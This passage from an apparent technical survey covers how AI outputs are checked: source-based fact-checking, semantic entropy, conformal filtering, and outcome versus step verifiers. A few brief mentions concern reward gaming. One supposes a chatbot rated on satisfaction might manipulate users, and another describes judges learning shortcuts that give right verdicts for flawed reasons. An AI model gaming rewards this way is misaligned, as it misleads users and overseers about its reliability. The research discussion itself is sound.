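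Human labels can also be wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that a model with web access, used to check the claims in ChatGPT's answers, agreed with human reviewers 75% of the time. OpenAI's staff examined the disagreements and found that the model tended to identify more real errors than the reviewers did. A checker with a low score may therefore be more accurate than the score suggests, particularly on flags that reviewers rejected.

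### Missing evidence

A checker that gets a claim wrong may have failed to find the evidence or may have misinterpreted it. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, separated these failures by testing Qwen 3.5, a small open model with 9 billion parameters, on 293 claims. They first searched tiny collections built from the known evidence. A single search found all the evidence needed for 226 of the 228 claims that had evidence, yet the system still labelled 34 clearly true or false claims "not enough information". The model had received the complete evidence for 33 of those 34 claims.

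The model itself reached no decision in 15 of the 33 cases. In the other 18, the system's safety rules overturned the model's verdict. One of these involved the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model found the right sentence and reasoned that it refuted the claim, but entered "supported" as its verdict. A safety rule changed this to "not enough information" because no passage backed the verdict.

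The researchers then checked the same claims against full collections, including 20.8 million passages from Wikipedia, and accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points. Letting the model plan further searches did not recover the loss. A stronger model would probably misread less, but it would still depend on what the search returns. Huang and colleagues rated the passages their searches found on five criteria: subject, patient group, trustworthiness, whether the passage took a position, and whether the excerpt was usable. Only 14.5% of the passages from the best search method met all five. For example, a search on a claim about a fixed adult dose of ibuprofen might return a passage that gives the dose per kilogram of body weight. In the fact-checker described in *R2VC* (2026), the most common search failure was returning a page about a different person or thing with a similar name.

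An automatic check works best when it treats "the sources contradict this" and "the search found nothing" as different results. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) reports a check of 20,092 claims from encyclopedia articles that models wrote from memory. As the topics became more obscure, the share of claims the checker could confirm fell from 94% to 56%, while the share it found false stayed below 2%. A filter that deletes every unconfirmed claim would remove 44% of the claims on the most obscure topics.

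*LLMPEDIA* attributes the drop to thin coverage in the sources and concludes that the model does not make more false statements on obscure topics. Thin coverage surely explains some of it, but the fact that sources don't contradict a claim is weak evidence that it is true. Min and colleagues chose only people with Wikipedia pages, and the supported share of ChatGPT's facts still fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. A visible "unconfirmed" label would serve users better than deleting unconfirmed claims or leaving them unmarked.

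### Answers that cite their sources

If the model cites a page for each statement, the checker can open that page instead of searching. It first has to confirm that the source exists, a simple lookup that can prevent serious mistakes. Hobbs and Hinson describe a US case from 2025 in which eight of nine citations from a law firm's AI tool were fictitious, and the court sanctioned three lawyers.

Deciding whether a real source supports a sentence is harder. At Hobbs and Hinson's own company, an AI-drafted message credited a lawyer with winning a court decision that he had only written about. The decision was real, and nobody noticed the error before the message went out. The GauntletScore system later flagged the error, but it misses about three in ten unsupported claims in answers from AI search engines.

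A citation by itself gives readers little assurance. In 2023, Min and colleagues found that PerplexityAI, a chatbot with a built-in search engine, gave citations for 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones. Newer models still add material that is not in their sources. Hobbs and Hinson quote an October 2026 ranking by the company Vectara, in which models summarise a document they have been given. The latest releases from four leading developers had hallucination rates of 6.5% to 19.2%, compared with 5.6% for the older GPT-4.1, from April 2025.

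Even a perfect check of this kind would establish only that the answer agrees with its source. Huang and colleagues found incorrect medical statements on pages from respected institutions, including UCLA Health, and a checker would pass an answer that copied one faithfully. A possible remedy is to consult several sources and give the better ones more weight. GauntletScore normally does this, but Hobbs and Hinson had to switch that feature off for the benchmark, so their results do not show how much it helps.

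### Asking the model again

Consistency checks need no source. They are based on the idea that details a model makes up tend to vary more between answers than facts it has learned. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* describes SelfCheckGPT, a 2023 method that has the model write several more answers to the same question and looks for sentences in the first answer that the others contradict.

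Semantic entropy turns the variation into a number. The system samples N answers, groups those with the same meaning and measures how widely the answers spread over the groups. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, give the formula:

SE = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of answers in group k. Suppose someone asks when warfarin was approved for human use, and six of ten answers give 1954, three give 1955 and one gives 1950. "In 1954" and "It was approved in 1954" belong to the same group. The entropy is

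−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90 nats

Entropy here is measured in nats, the unit that comes with natural logarithms. Ten different answers would give the maximum entropy, ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. If all ten answers gave the wrong year, 1955, the entropy would be 0, the same as if all ten were right. An error that the model repeats in every answer therefore passes the check.

Such errors are common. Pawar and colleagues at the bank BNY sampled answers to seven sets of questions. Depending on the set, all the samples had the same meaning for 39% to 99% of the questions the model got wrong. They measured detectors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen right one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Standard semantic entropy scored between 0.48 and 0.62 on GPT-5.4, so it was close to useless for that model.

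Other signals can recover some of the loss. A model may give several tokens similar probabilities even when all its samples have the same meaning, so Pawar and colleagues also used token probabilities. The best method for each set of questions reached 0.67 to 0.81 on GPT-5.4, but no single method was best on every set, and each set had at most 200 questions. To choose a method, a developer would need labelled examples from the intended use.

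These detectors may also mostly flag answers in which the model already expresses uncertainty. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) found this pattern when it re-tested 14 methods on two models. Users can see that uncertainty for themselves, so they most need a detector to flag errors that are stated confidently.

In a long answer, a model that has invented a university for somebody may also invent a degree and a supervisor to match. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) compared the first false claim in a run with the false claims directly after it, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. There were nearly four times as many later claims as first ones, and their semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower. A semantic-entropy detector tuned to catch the first false claim would therefore miss many of the later ones.

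In Obeso and colleagues' tests on long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, detectors that use the model's internal activations scored 0.90, against 0.71 for semantic entropy. Consistency checks such as semantic entropy are still useful when a model's developer gives no access to activations and no source covers the question. However, checking 30 claims by turning each into a question and sampling ten answers requires 300 extra generations.

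### Deleting claims with a guarantee

In conformal filtering, a program deletes claims that score below a cutoff. The method uses labelled data to choose the cutoff and attaches a probability to the result. Mohri and Hashimoto applied it to language models in 2024, and *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure.

The developer collects n questions like those users will ask, has the model answer them, and labels every claim in the answers as true or false. The checker scores the same claims. For each answer, the developer finds the lowest cut-off that would have removed all the false claims. Suppose the true claims in one answer scored 0.95, 0.85 and 0.60, and a false one scored 0.70. Only claims that score above the cut-off stay, so the cut-off for this answer is 0.70, which also removes the true claim that scored 0.60.

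The developer then sorts the n cut-offs from lowest to highest and takes the one in this position, rounded up:

(n + 1) × (1 − α)

Here α is the failure rate that the developer will accept. With 99 labelled answers and an α of 10%, the position is 100 × 0.9, or 90th. For each new answer, the program deletes every claim that does not score above that cut-off, which gives the guarantee

P(every remaining claim is true) ≥ 1 − α

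The new answer also has a lowest safe cut-off, though nobody knows it. If the new question resembles the labelled ones, its cut-off is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the other 99. Statisticians call this assumption exchangeability. The chance that the new cut-off is no higher than the 90th is therefore at least 90%. The guarantee holds even if the scores are poor, but poor scores lead to more deletions.

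The guarantee is hard to meet because it covers the whole answer. If each remaining claim has an independent 1% chance of being false, an answer with 30 claims is entirely true only 74% of the time. To reach 90%, the chance of error per claim must fall to about 1 in 285. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) therefore evaluates this kind of filter by how many claims it keeps.

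Chen and colleagues tested the filter on biographies, mathematics problems and questions people had typed into search engines, with answers from GPT-5-nano and several open models. At strict settings, the filter often removed every claim. An empty answer counts as a success under the guarantee because it contains no false claim. If 40% of answers are empty and 10% of all answers contain an error, the 90% guarantee holds, but one in six of the non-empty answers contains an error.

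The filter also failed when the new answers differed from the labelled ones. When the cut-off was based on GPT-4's answers, the share of Qwen3-4B's answers that were fully true could fall below the promised level, most clearly in mathematics. Replacing some of the true claims with plausible false ones had the same effect. Adding similar false claims to the labelled data restored the guarantee, but the filter then left many more answers empty.

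Developers can relabel data whenever they change the model or notice new kinds of questions, although they may notice late. They can also seek more than an average guarantee, since a filter that meets its target on 90% of all questions might meet it on 98% of common ones and only 60% of rare ones. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes work by Cherian and colleagues in 2024 that extends the guarantee to separate groups of questions. This helps with known groups but not with kinds of questions missing from the labelled data.

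With better scores, fewer claims have to be deleted, and getting better scores doesn't require a large model. On the biographies, a small model trained to judge whether one text supports another did as well as or better than language models asked to rate each claim, with far less computation.

### True claims that mislead

All these methods check only what an answer contains, so they can't detect omissions. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate and explains how she lost her place in the line of succession, but leaves out how she regained it and became queen. A filter can make this problem worse by deleting an answer's most important claim.

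The SAFE paper combines precision with recall to reward completeness, where recall is the number of supported facts relative to a target. *FactAlign* (2024) uses a target of 100. An answer with 20 facts, all supported, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2, for a combined score of 0.33. An answer with 80 supported facts and 20 unsupported ones scores 0.8. The combined score favours long answers and counts a trivial fact as much as an important one.

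A list of essential points is a better test. Huang and colleagues mention a medical evaluation that uses "must-have" statements from answers written by physicians. Somebody has to write such a list in advance, so it suits common questions about warfarin better than unpredictable questions from users. Developers can at least report how many correct claims remain. In OpenAI's tests on ChatGPT traffic, 4.5% of the claims from its model gpt-5-thinking were incorrect, compared with 12.7% for the older o3. The number of correct claims per answer fell only from 7.7 to 7.2, so the newer model did not achieve its lower error rate simply by writing much less.

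True claims can also mislead when combined. "Paracetamol is safe with warfarin" and "adults can take up to eight 500 mg tablets of paracetamol in 24 hours" are both defensible alone. Together, they suggest that somebody on warfarin can take eight tablets every day, even though the NHS warns about regular high doses. Benchmarks that label each claim separately do not count this as an error, so their results cannot show how often it happens.

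One remedy is to show the checker the surrounding text. OpenAI's grader receives claims in batches of ten, together with the user's question and the full answer. But a checker that judges everything at once can miss a single wrong detail. In Hobbs and Hinson's tests on news summaries, their system was right about 15 summaries that one of its models got wrong when reading each summary whole. In eight of those cases, the system had to read one sentence at a time to isolate a single wrong detail. A careful system would check sentences one at a time and also give the checker the surrounding text.

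*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends conformal filtering to chains of reasoning, so that a conclusion stays only if the claims it depends on also stay. According to *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026), this method requires knowing which claims depend on which, and that information may not be available. The method also cannot add a warning that the model left out.

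### Judges that repeat the writer's mistakes

Models also tend to accept their own mistakes in long answers. Min and colleagues had ChatGPT judge the facts in biographies it had written. Without any source, it accepted 90.1% of them, while human checkers found support for only 58.3%. When given passages from Wikipedia, ChatGPT accepted 65.1%, much closer to the human figure. This is a strong reason to check answers against sources, even when a capable model does the checking.

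The other common remedy is to use judges from different companies. On LLM-AggreFact, the two fast models in Hobbs and Hinson's system settled a fifth of the claims by confidently agreeing that the source supported them, and they were right 98.7% of the time. Only 78% of all claims in the benchmark were supported, so their agreement did add reliability, though these were probably the easier claims. Over the full benchmark, the combined system beat each of the two fast models by about two points of balanced accuracy. On a sample of 2,992 claims, it beat the third and most expensive model by only 0.37 points, which could be chance. Once a strong judge has the right document, adding others seems to improve accuracy very little.

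## Should a verifier judge the whole answer or each reasoning step?

An outcome verifier (or outcome reward model) gives a whole solution one score, while a step verifier (or process reward model) scores each step of the written reasoning. Much of the evidence cited for "process supervision", meaning feedback on steps, comes from using step verifiers to rank finished solutions, without changing the model that writes them.

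In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) kept the answering model fixed and used feedback on reasoning steps to train only the verifier. They measured how often the top-ranked of many solutions had the right answer. The results therefore concern output checking and don't show whether step rewards would improve the answering model's own reasoning. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), nevertheless describes a model trained "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning".

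### Turning step scores into one score

To rank solutions by their step scores, a program has to reduce each solution's scores to one number. Suppose a verifier gives the four steps of a solution scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.97. The product is 0.50, the minimum 0.60, the average 0.86 and the last score 0.97. Lightman and colleagues used the product, which estimates the chance that every step is right. The minimum rates a solution by its weakest step, while the average can stay high despite a fatal mistake if most steps are good.

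*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared these four rules on solutions from five answering models. With 16 solutions per question, the minimum and the product gave accuracies within half a point of each other for every model. Accuracy with the average was up to 2.5 points lower than with the minimum.

### Where step labels come from

A program can check a final answer against an answer key, but no key exists for the steps, so Lightman and colleagues paid people to mark each step as positive, negative or neutral. Neutral steps were valid but misleading or unhelpful. They trained the verifier only on the labels up to the first mistake in each solution. They mostly showed the labellers solutions that the current verifier rated highly but that had wrong final answers, because the verifier must have misjudged at least one step in each.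 In a smaller simulation, labels on solutions chosen this way were about 2.6 times as useful as labels on solutions chosen at random.

Trial completions can score reasoning steps without human labour. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes how a model continues the solution several times from the end of a step. The step's score is the share of continuations that reach the known answer, so if six of eight do, the step scores 0.75. But the score can be too high if the model recovers from a wrong step, or too low if the model fails after a correct step because the rest of the problem is hard.

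These labels can be poor. ProcessBench uses human-checked mathematics solutions to test whether a verifier can find the first wrong step or recognise that there is none. Its F1 score combines success at both tasks on a scale of 0 to 100. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) lists two verifiers built on the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The one trained on trial completions scored 28.9 and the one trained on human labels scored 56.5, although the training solutions also differed. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) reports a similar score of 27.7 for trial-completion labels. Cleaning the labels seems to help. SCAN, a method that filters out noise, reached 61.7 with a newer Qwen model.

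Another model can also label the steps. In Lee and colleagues' study, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct received each question, its correct answer and a solution, and had to name the first bad step, where "bad" included steps that were merely hard to verify. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to make automatic labels more reliable. One is to use formal verification tools, which can label steps accurately if the steps can be translated into formal logic. The other is to ask people only about steps on which the automatic signals are uncertain, as a system called ActPRM does.

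### The 2023 result in mathematics

Lightman and colleagues released their human labels as PRM800K, which contains 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. They tested on 500 other problems from the MATH benchmark. A model based on GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each problem, and each method picked one. The step verifier's choice reached the right final answer on 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for an outcome verifier and 69.6% for majority vote. The step verifier's lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from.

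The outcome verifier's training set was ten times as large as the step verifier's, which consisted mostly of convincing wrong solutions. To remove these differences, Lightman and colleagues trained smaller verifiers on identical solutions labeled by the large step verifier. Those trained on step labels still did better than those trained on whole-solution labels. Whole-solution labels from the large verifier also worked better than labels from an answer key, which mark any solution with the right final answer as correct, even if the reasoning is wrong.

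The step verifier also did better on 234 questions from recent US school exams and competitions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Its choices were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome verifier and 61.3% for majority voting. All of these subjects involve calculation, and OpenAI said at the time that it did not know how far the results would extend beyond mathematics.

### Fourteen subjects instead of one

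Lee and colleagues tested this by training four types of verifier from the same base model. Two types, one for outcomes and one for steps, output only scores. The other two first write a critique of the solution. The outcome version then outputs "Yes" or "No" for whether the answer is correct, and its score is the probability of "Yes" relative to "No", averaged over several critiques. The step version judges each step, stops at the first one it labels wrong, and then judges the solution.

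In mathematics, with PRM800K as training data, the step verifier beat the outcome verifier when both gave only a score, as it had in 2023. Both verifiers that wrote critiques did better than these, with the outcome version slightly ahead. So even in mathematics, judging steps had a clear advantage only among verifiers that did not write out their reasoning.

The wider test used MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions, most with ten options, in 14 subject groups including law, health, history and engineering. The table gives the percentage of 2,063 questions answered correctly when each method picks from 16 solutions.

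| Answering model | One answer | Majority vote | Outcome score | Step score | Outcome critique | Step critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 40.4 | 48.4 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.0 | 62.5 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 70.1 | 67.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.3 | 57.5 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 70.0 | 64.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.4 | 55.0 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 64.6 | 62.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 65.9 | 72.0 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 76.0 | 73.8 |

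The score-only outcome and step verifiers performed about equally well, so step labels no longer gave an advantage. Outcome verifiers that wrote critiques were best for every answering model, beating the step version by 2.2 to 5.6 points. They also did best on the science questions in GPQA-Diamond. On medical and legal exam questions, both critique-writing types clearly beat the score-only ones. The outcome version beat the step version on solutions from SmolLM3-3B and roughly tied with it on those from Gemma-2-9B.

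Outcome verifiers do use the reasoning. Their performance dropped sharply when Lee and colleagues replaced the intermediate steps of some mathematics solutions with steps from other solutions. But the MMLU-Pro test counts only final answers, and a guess among ten options is right a tenth of the time. A verifier gets full credit for picking a solution that guessed correctly, so the test results are better evidence about whether verifiers pick correct answers than about whether they pick sound explanations.

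### Small errors add up over many steps

Suppose a step verifier wrongly rejects 2% of good steps, makes its mistakes independently, and accepts a solution only if every step passes. It will accept a sound 10-step solution 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰), but a sound 50-step solution only 36% of the time.

Ranking has a similar problem when solutions differ in length. If the verifier gives every step of a sound 50-step solution 0.98, the product is 0.36. A flawed 10-step solution with nine scores of 0.98 and one of 0.50 gets 0.42 and ranks higher. Ranking by the minimum step score would put the sound solution first here, but the minimum also tends to fall as solutions get longer, because each extra step adds another chance of a mistakenly low score.

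Lee and colleagues prove a version of this for step scores that a program multiplies. They define the error as the difference between the logarithm of the verifier's score and the logarithm of the true probability that the solution is right. For a solution with T steps,

average squared error ≥ (σ² − 2kρ) × T

Here σ² is the average variance of the error at each step. The term 2kρ allows for errors within k steps of each other partly cancelling out, and ρ limits how much they can cancel. For outcome verifiers, the corresponding limit does not grow with T, but this follows from assuming that their errors stay bounded however long the solution is. The theorem therefore explains how step errors could accumulate, but it does not show that outcome verifiers cope well with long solutions.

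On MMLU-Pro, both types of step verifier lost more accuracy than the outcome verifiers as solutions grew from one or two steps to more than 14. Across subjects, the step critique's improvement over majority vote tended to be smaller where solutions were longer (a correlation of −0.61), while the outcome critique's improvement tended to be larger (+0.40). The score-only step verifier's improvement had almost no correlation with length (−0.06), so length does not explain its results nearly as well.

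Long solutions also give a model more chances to make a mistake and then correct it. Step verifiers usually learn to treat everything after a wrong step as wrong, so they reject these solutions. In ProcessBench, 15.3% of solutions contained a wrong step but ended with the right answer. Step verifiers did particularly badly on them, and larger step verifiers did worse than smaller ones. Lee and colleagues count every rejection of such a solution as an error. That is fair if the model corrected its mistake, but some of these solutions may have reached the right answer by luck, and a user who needs sound reasoning would want a verifier to reject those.

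### Noisy labels and missing long solutions

Step labels are harder to get right outside mathematics, since checking a legal or medical argument takes an expert. Labelling errors also accumulate over long solutions. If a labelling model wrongly marks 2% of good steps as bad, only 36% of sound 50-step solutions will have every step labelled correctly.

Lee and colleagues randomly flipped some of the human labels in PRM800K to see how much such noise matters. The score-only step verifier's performance fell sharply, while the step critique's fell much less. The step critique's weakness on the 14 subjects seems to come from how researchers prepare its training data. A large model writes sample critiques, and the researchers keep only those that agree with the labels. An outcome critique has to match only one label, but a step critique has to match every label up to the first error, which is less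 likely in a long solution.

This filter kept training critiques for 51% of solutions in the outcome version. In the step version, it kept them for 28% of solutions overall and 13.5% of those in engineering. The step verifier therefore learned mostly from short solutions but had to judge long ones. Among the 14 subjects, it improved least over majority vote where this mismatch was largest.

Two attempted fixes had little effect on accuracy. Relabelling the steps with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash raised the share of solutions kept to 44%, and loosening the filter raised it to 45.5%. Each change improved the step critique's accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B's solutions by about 0.6 points, leaving it more than five points behind the outcome critique. The new labels improved the score-only step verifier by one point. Better labels may still matter, but these experiments give little reason to expect them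 to close the gap alone.

### Verifiers that reason about each step

The best-known step verifier that reasons before judging is ThinkPRM, which Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Process Reward Models That Think*. They took models that already wrote long reasoning and trained them on 1,000 critiques whose verdicts matched the human labels in PRM800K, using about 8,000 step labels in total. A score-only verifier built from the same base model and trained on 712,000 labels scored up to 8 points lower on ProcessBench.

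This training covered only mathematics, yet ThinkPRM beat the score-only verifier by 8% on physics questions and 4.5% on programming tasks. The tests were small; the physics set had 86 questions, so 8% is about seven of them. Khalifa and colleagues compared ThinkPRM with score-only step verifiers, untrained judges and majority vote, but not with a trained outcome verifier that also wrote critiques. Lee and colleagues made that comparison, using the ThinkPRM recipe for their step critique. Together, the studies suggest that writing a critique helps more than dividing the verdict into steps.

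The critiques add a lot of computation. ThinkPRM's critiques are usually 1,000 to 5,000 tokens long. At 15 milliseconds per token, the limit in MLCommons' interactive speed test, one critique would take 15 to 75 seconds. On MMLU-Pro, Lee and colleagues measured average processing times per solution of 0.0005 seconds for score-only verifiers, 0.0306 for the step critique and 0.0571 for the outcome critique. These averages are useful for comparing how much computation each method needs, but they do not show how long one user would wait. The outcome critique takes over 100 times as long as a score-only verifier. The step critique is faster than the outcome critique because it stops at the first error, but it can then miss a later correction.

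Khalifa and colleagues also found that once ThinkPRM judges one step wrong, it becomes more likely to reject the steps that follow. Its scores tend to cluster near 0 or 1, which makes it harder to choose between several solutions that all look good.

### Tying the steps to the outcome

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, address compounding by training all the step scores together. For each step t, their verifier estimates h(t), the chance that the reasoning goes wrong at that step, given that it was right until then. The chance that the whole solution is right is then

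S = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T))

Training raises S for solutions with right answers, lowers it for the others, and teaches the verifier where the first error is. If the verifier gives each step of a sound 50-step solution a 2% chance of going wrong, S is only 0.36, so training lowers all 50 estimates. Their average has to fall to about 0.2% for S to reach 0.90.

This method adds no critique, so it takes about as much computation to use as any other score-only verifier. It improves accuracy modestly. On 500 MATH problems with 128 solutions each, verifiers built on Qwen2.5-3B picked a right answer 56.6% of the time with this method, 54.6% with ordinary step scores and 49.2% with an outcome score. The best competing step method reached 55.8%. Zhang and colleagues tested only mathematics, where step verifiers already did well.

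Step scores can also guide a solution before it is finished. In beam search, a program keeps the most promising partial solutions and extends them. With the largest search budget and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the new method solved 64.1% of the MATH problems, compared with 60.1% for ordinary step scores and 60.7% for an outcome verifier. The verifier in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) both chooses an agent's next action and ranks finished answers. Its ranking raised accuracy on AIME mathematics problems from 71.5% to 90.0%.

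Fan and colleagues train a verifier without step labels. It writes a critique, labels every step and gives an overall verdict, but training rewards it only when the verdict is right. Finding the faulty step often helps the verifier reach the right verdict, so it can also learn to label steps. Training on 3,200 solutions raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's ProcessBench score from 60.3 to 85.2. ThinkPRM's 14-billion-parameter version scored 59.1, and GPT-5.4, without special training, scored 79.4.

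Training made the verifier much better at finding errors but hardly better at choosing answers. When it picked from eight solutions on five mathematics benchmarks, average accuracy rose only from 72.8% to 73.3%. Majority vote scored 67.8%, and a perfect verifier would have reached 78.1%. A step verifier may therefore be more useful for showing people where a solution fails than for choosing which solution to show them.

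Training a related Qwen model improved its ProcessBench score by 13.9 points with critiques but only 0.7 without them. The outputs averaged 1,829 tokens with critiques and 48 without.

Fan and colleagues also derive a condition for when this training should work:

information about the steps in the critique ≥ A − B − C

A is the uncertainty about the verdict before the verifier writes its critique. B reflects how often the final verdict is wrong, and C is the uncertainty that would remain if we knew which steps were right. Suppose the verdict starts as a coin toss, so A is one bit, and ends up wrong 10% of the time, which makes B about 0.47 bits. If knowing the steps leaves 0.1 bits of uncertainty, the critique must contain at least 0.43 bits of information about the steps. If it leaves 0.5 bits, the minimum is 0.03 bits.

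In mathematics, the steps largely determine the answer, so C is small. But an agent that uses tools may fail because it never took a necessary action, even if every action it took was reasonable. On tool-use tasks, the same 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy at finding the first error rose only from 43.7% to 49.1%.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A verifier that learns only from verdicts can also learn shortcuts. One of Fan and colleagues' weaker models kept getting better at judging whole solutions, but its step labels improved early and then got worse. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that models very rarely reach right answers through invalid reasoning when solving mathematics problems, but often give flawed reasons for a right verdict when comparing two answers. With only two possible verdicts, a guess is right half the time. *PRIME* (2026),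 a benchmark in mathematics and engineering, tests whether verifiers reject solutions with a correct final answer but an inconsistent derivation.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, studied the reasons judges give for their verdicts, not the steps of the solution being judged. They split experts' explanations for preferring one answer over another into short points and measured how many of those points a model also gave. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the preferred answer about equally often, but o3-mini gave almost 50% fewer of the experts' reasons. In one example, a user wanted advertisements within a limit of 100 characters. Both models chose the right set, but o3 checked the length, while o3-mini relied on the heading "Under 100 Characters".

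Training a judge only on its verdicts made its reasons worse. It gave 21% of the points that experts made, down from 25%, and the share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Wang and colleagues then multiplied the reward for a right verdict by a score for matching the experts' reasons, so the judge needed both. With this training, the judge gave 37% of the experts' points, and its average accuracy on two benchmarks for judges was 84.6%, compared with 80.3% after verdict-only training.

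The share of matching reasons rose much less on creative writing, which was not in the training data, going from 23.9% to 25.3%. The method also needs experts to write down their reasons and another model to compare those reasons with the judge's during training. The judge gets no credit for finding a real flaw that the experts missed.

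## Does rewarding correct steps in training produce sounder reasoning?

Step verifiers can rank solutions that a model has already written. Developers can also use judgements about steps as a training reward, which should make the model more likely to write sound steps.

Suppose a pharmacy has seven boxes of 12 tablets, gives away 30 tablets and divides the rest equally among six patients. The correct working is 7 × 12 = 84, 84 − 30 = 54 and 54 ÷ 6 = 9 tablets each. A model might instead write 7 × 12 = 74, 74 − 30 = 54 and 54 ÷ 6 = 9. The first result is ten too low and the second is ten too high, since 74 − 30 is 44, so the errors cancel and the final answer is right. An outcome reward gives both solutions 1. A process reward equal to the share of correct steps gives the correct solution 1 and the flawed one 1/3.

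Another solution might get the first two steps right and the third wrong, writing 54 ÷ 6 = 8. It scores 0 for its outcome and 2/3 for its steps, so a process reward alone ranks this wrong answer above the lucky right one. Adding the two rewards gives the flawless solution 2, the lucky one 1.33 and this one 0.67.

Outcome rewards still discourage most bad arithmetic. A model that often writes 7 × 12 = 74 will usually reach a wrong answer and lose the reward, because a second error rarely cancels the first. The errors that remain after training are those that don't change the final answer.

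### The first comparison, on school mathematics

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made the first controlled comparison in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They trained a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters on GSM8K word problems. One version learned only from final answers. It wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and the researchers trained it on those with the right answer, then repeated the cycle. Another version learned to imitate the worked solutions people had written for the dataset. In the test, each version answered by majority vote among 96 solutions.

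The two versions gave wrong final answers about equally often, on 23.5% of the questions with outcome training and 22.3% with imitation. But among solutions with correct final answers, human raters found at least one wrong step in 19.8% of those from the outcome-trained version, compared with 11.4% of those from the imitation-trained version. For example, one solution reached the right number of face masks after stating that "there are 2 days in a day".

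The reasoning figures are rough, because they come from 200 solutions per model and the raters often disagreed. If an error counts only when both raters saw it, the rates are 7.9% and 4.8%. If one rater is enough, they are 31.7% and 18.0%. Imitation has the lower error rate either way. But it needs far more human work, since each written solution contains hundreds of tokens, compared with one to four for a final answer.

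Imitating good solutions is a form of process feedback, but it differs from rewarding steps. Uesato and colleagues tested step rewards separately, starting with a model already trained to imitate good solutions. They trained it further with a step verifier, which chose the best of 96 candidates for each next step, and used the same verifier to pick the final solution. Reasoning errors fell to 3.8% and wrong answers to 12.9%. An outcome verifier in the same role did just as well, with 3.4% and 12.7%. Without any further training, the imitating model already reached 3.5% reasoning errors when a step verifier ranked its solutions, so most of the improvement in reasoning came from picking solutions.

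The outcome verifier probably did well because it had learned to judge steps. It was trained only on final-answer labels, yet its scores agreed with human step labels 85% of the time and with the final-answer labels only 77%. In school mathematics, spotting a bad step may be easier than working out the answer independently. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may not carry over to other subjects. A false step in a mathematics problem usually leads to a wrong answer, but a chatbot rated on user satisfaction might score better by manipulating users.

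Sounder reasoning also made output checking more effective. When the system withheld the 30% of answers that its verifier scored lowest, the error rate fell to a fifth of its original level for the imitating version, but only to a third for the outcome-trained one. A verifier that relies on the steps may be less able to identify wrong answers when right answers often follow wrong steps.

### Checking every claim in a chess analysis

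Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, rewarded individual claims without using a second language model to judge them. Their main task was to find the best move in a chess position, with an average of 27 legal moves. Chess suits this experiment because a program can check what the model writes about each move. The rules settle whether a move captures a piece or gives check. The researchers used Stockfish, a very strong chess program, to estimate the chance of winning and the likely continuation. The checking program can compare the model's numbers and lists of moves exactly with Stockfish's, but Stockfish's are themselves estimates.

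Free-form reasoning is hard for a simple program to read, so the researchers first trained the model on 10,000 artificial analyses in a fixed format. Each one goes through candidate moves in turn and states what the move captures, whether it gives check or leads to mate, how far ahead the player would be, the chance of winning and the likely next moves. It ends by naming the best move. Reinforcement learning with GRPO followed, using this reward:

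total reward = format score + answer score + (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …)

Each r is the score for one type of claim, between 0 and 1, and the weights w add up to 1. A stated chance of winning gets full credit if it is within 0.1 percentage points of Stockfish's figure and none if it is off by ten points or more, with credit falling linearly in between. If Stockfish gives 87% and the model writes 84%, the claim earns 1 − (3 − 0.1)/(10 − 0.1), or about 0.71. A missing claim earns nothing. One of the scores is for consistency, which means the model's final move is the one it gave the highest chance of winning.

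During training, the weights shift towards the types of claim the model gets wrong most. If the model averages 0.9 on one type and 0.3 on another, their weights would be 0.35 and 0.65. Without this adjustment, the model tends to master the easy claims, such as checks, and stop improving on the hard ones.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters.

| Measure | Format training only | Answer reward added | Answer and step rewards added |
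|---|---|---|---|
| Best move found | 21.2% | 53.4% | 53.6% |
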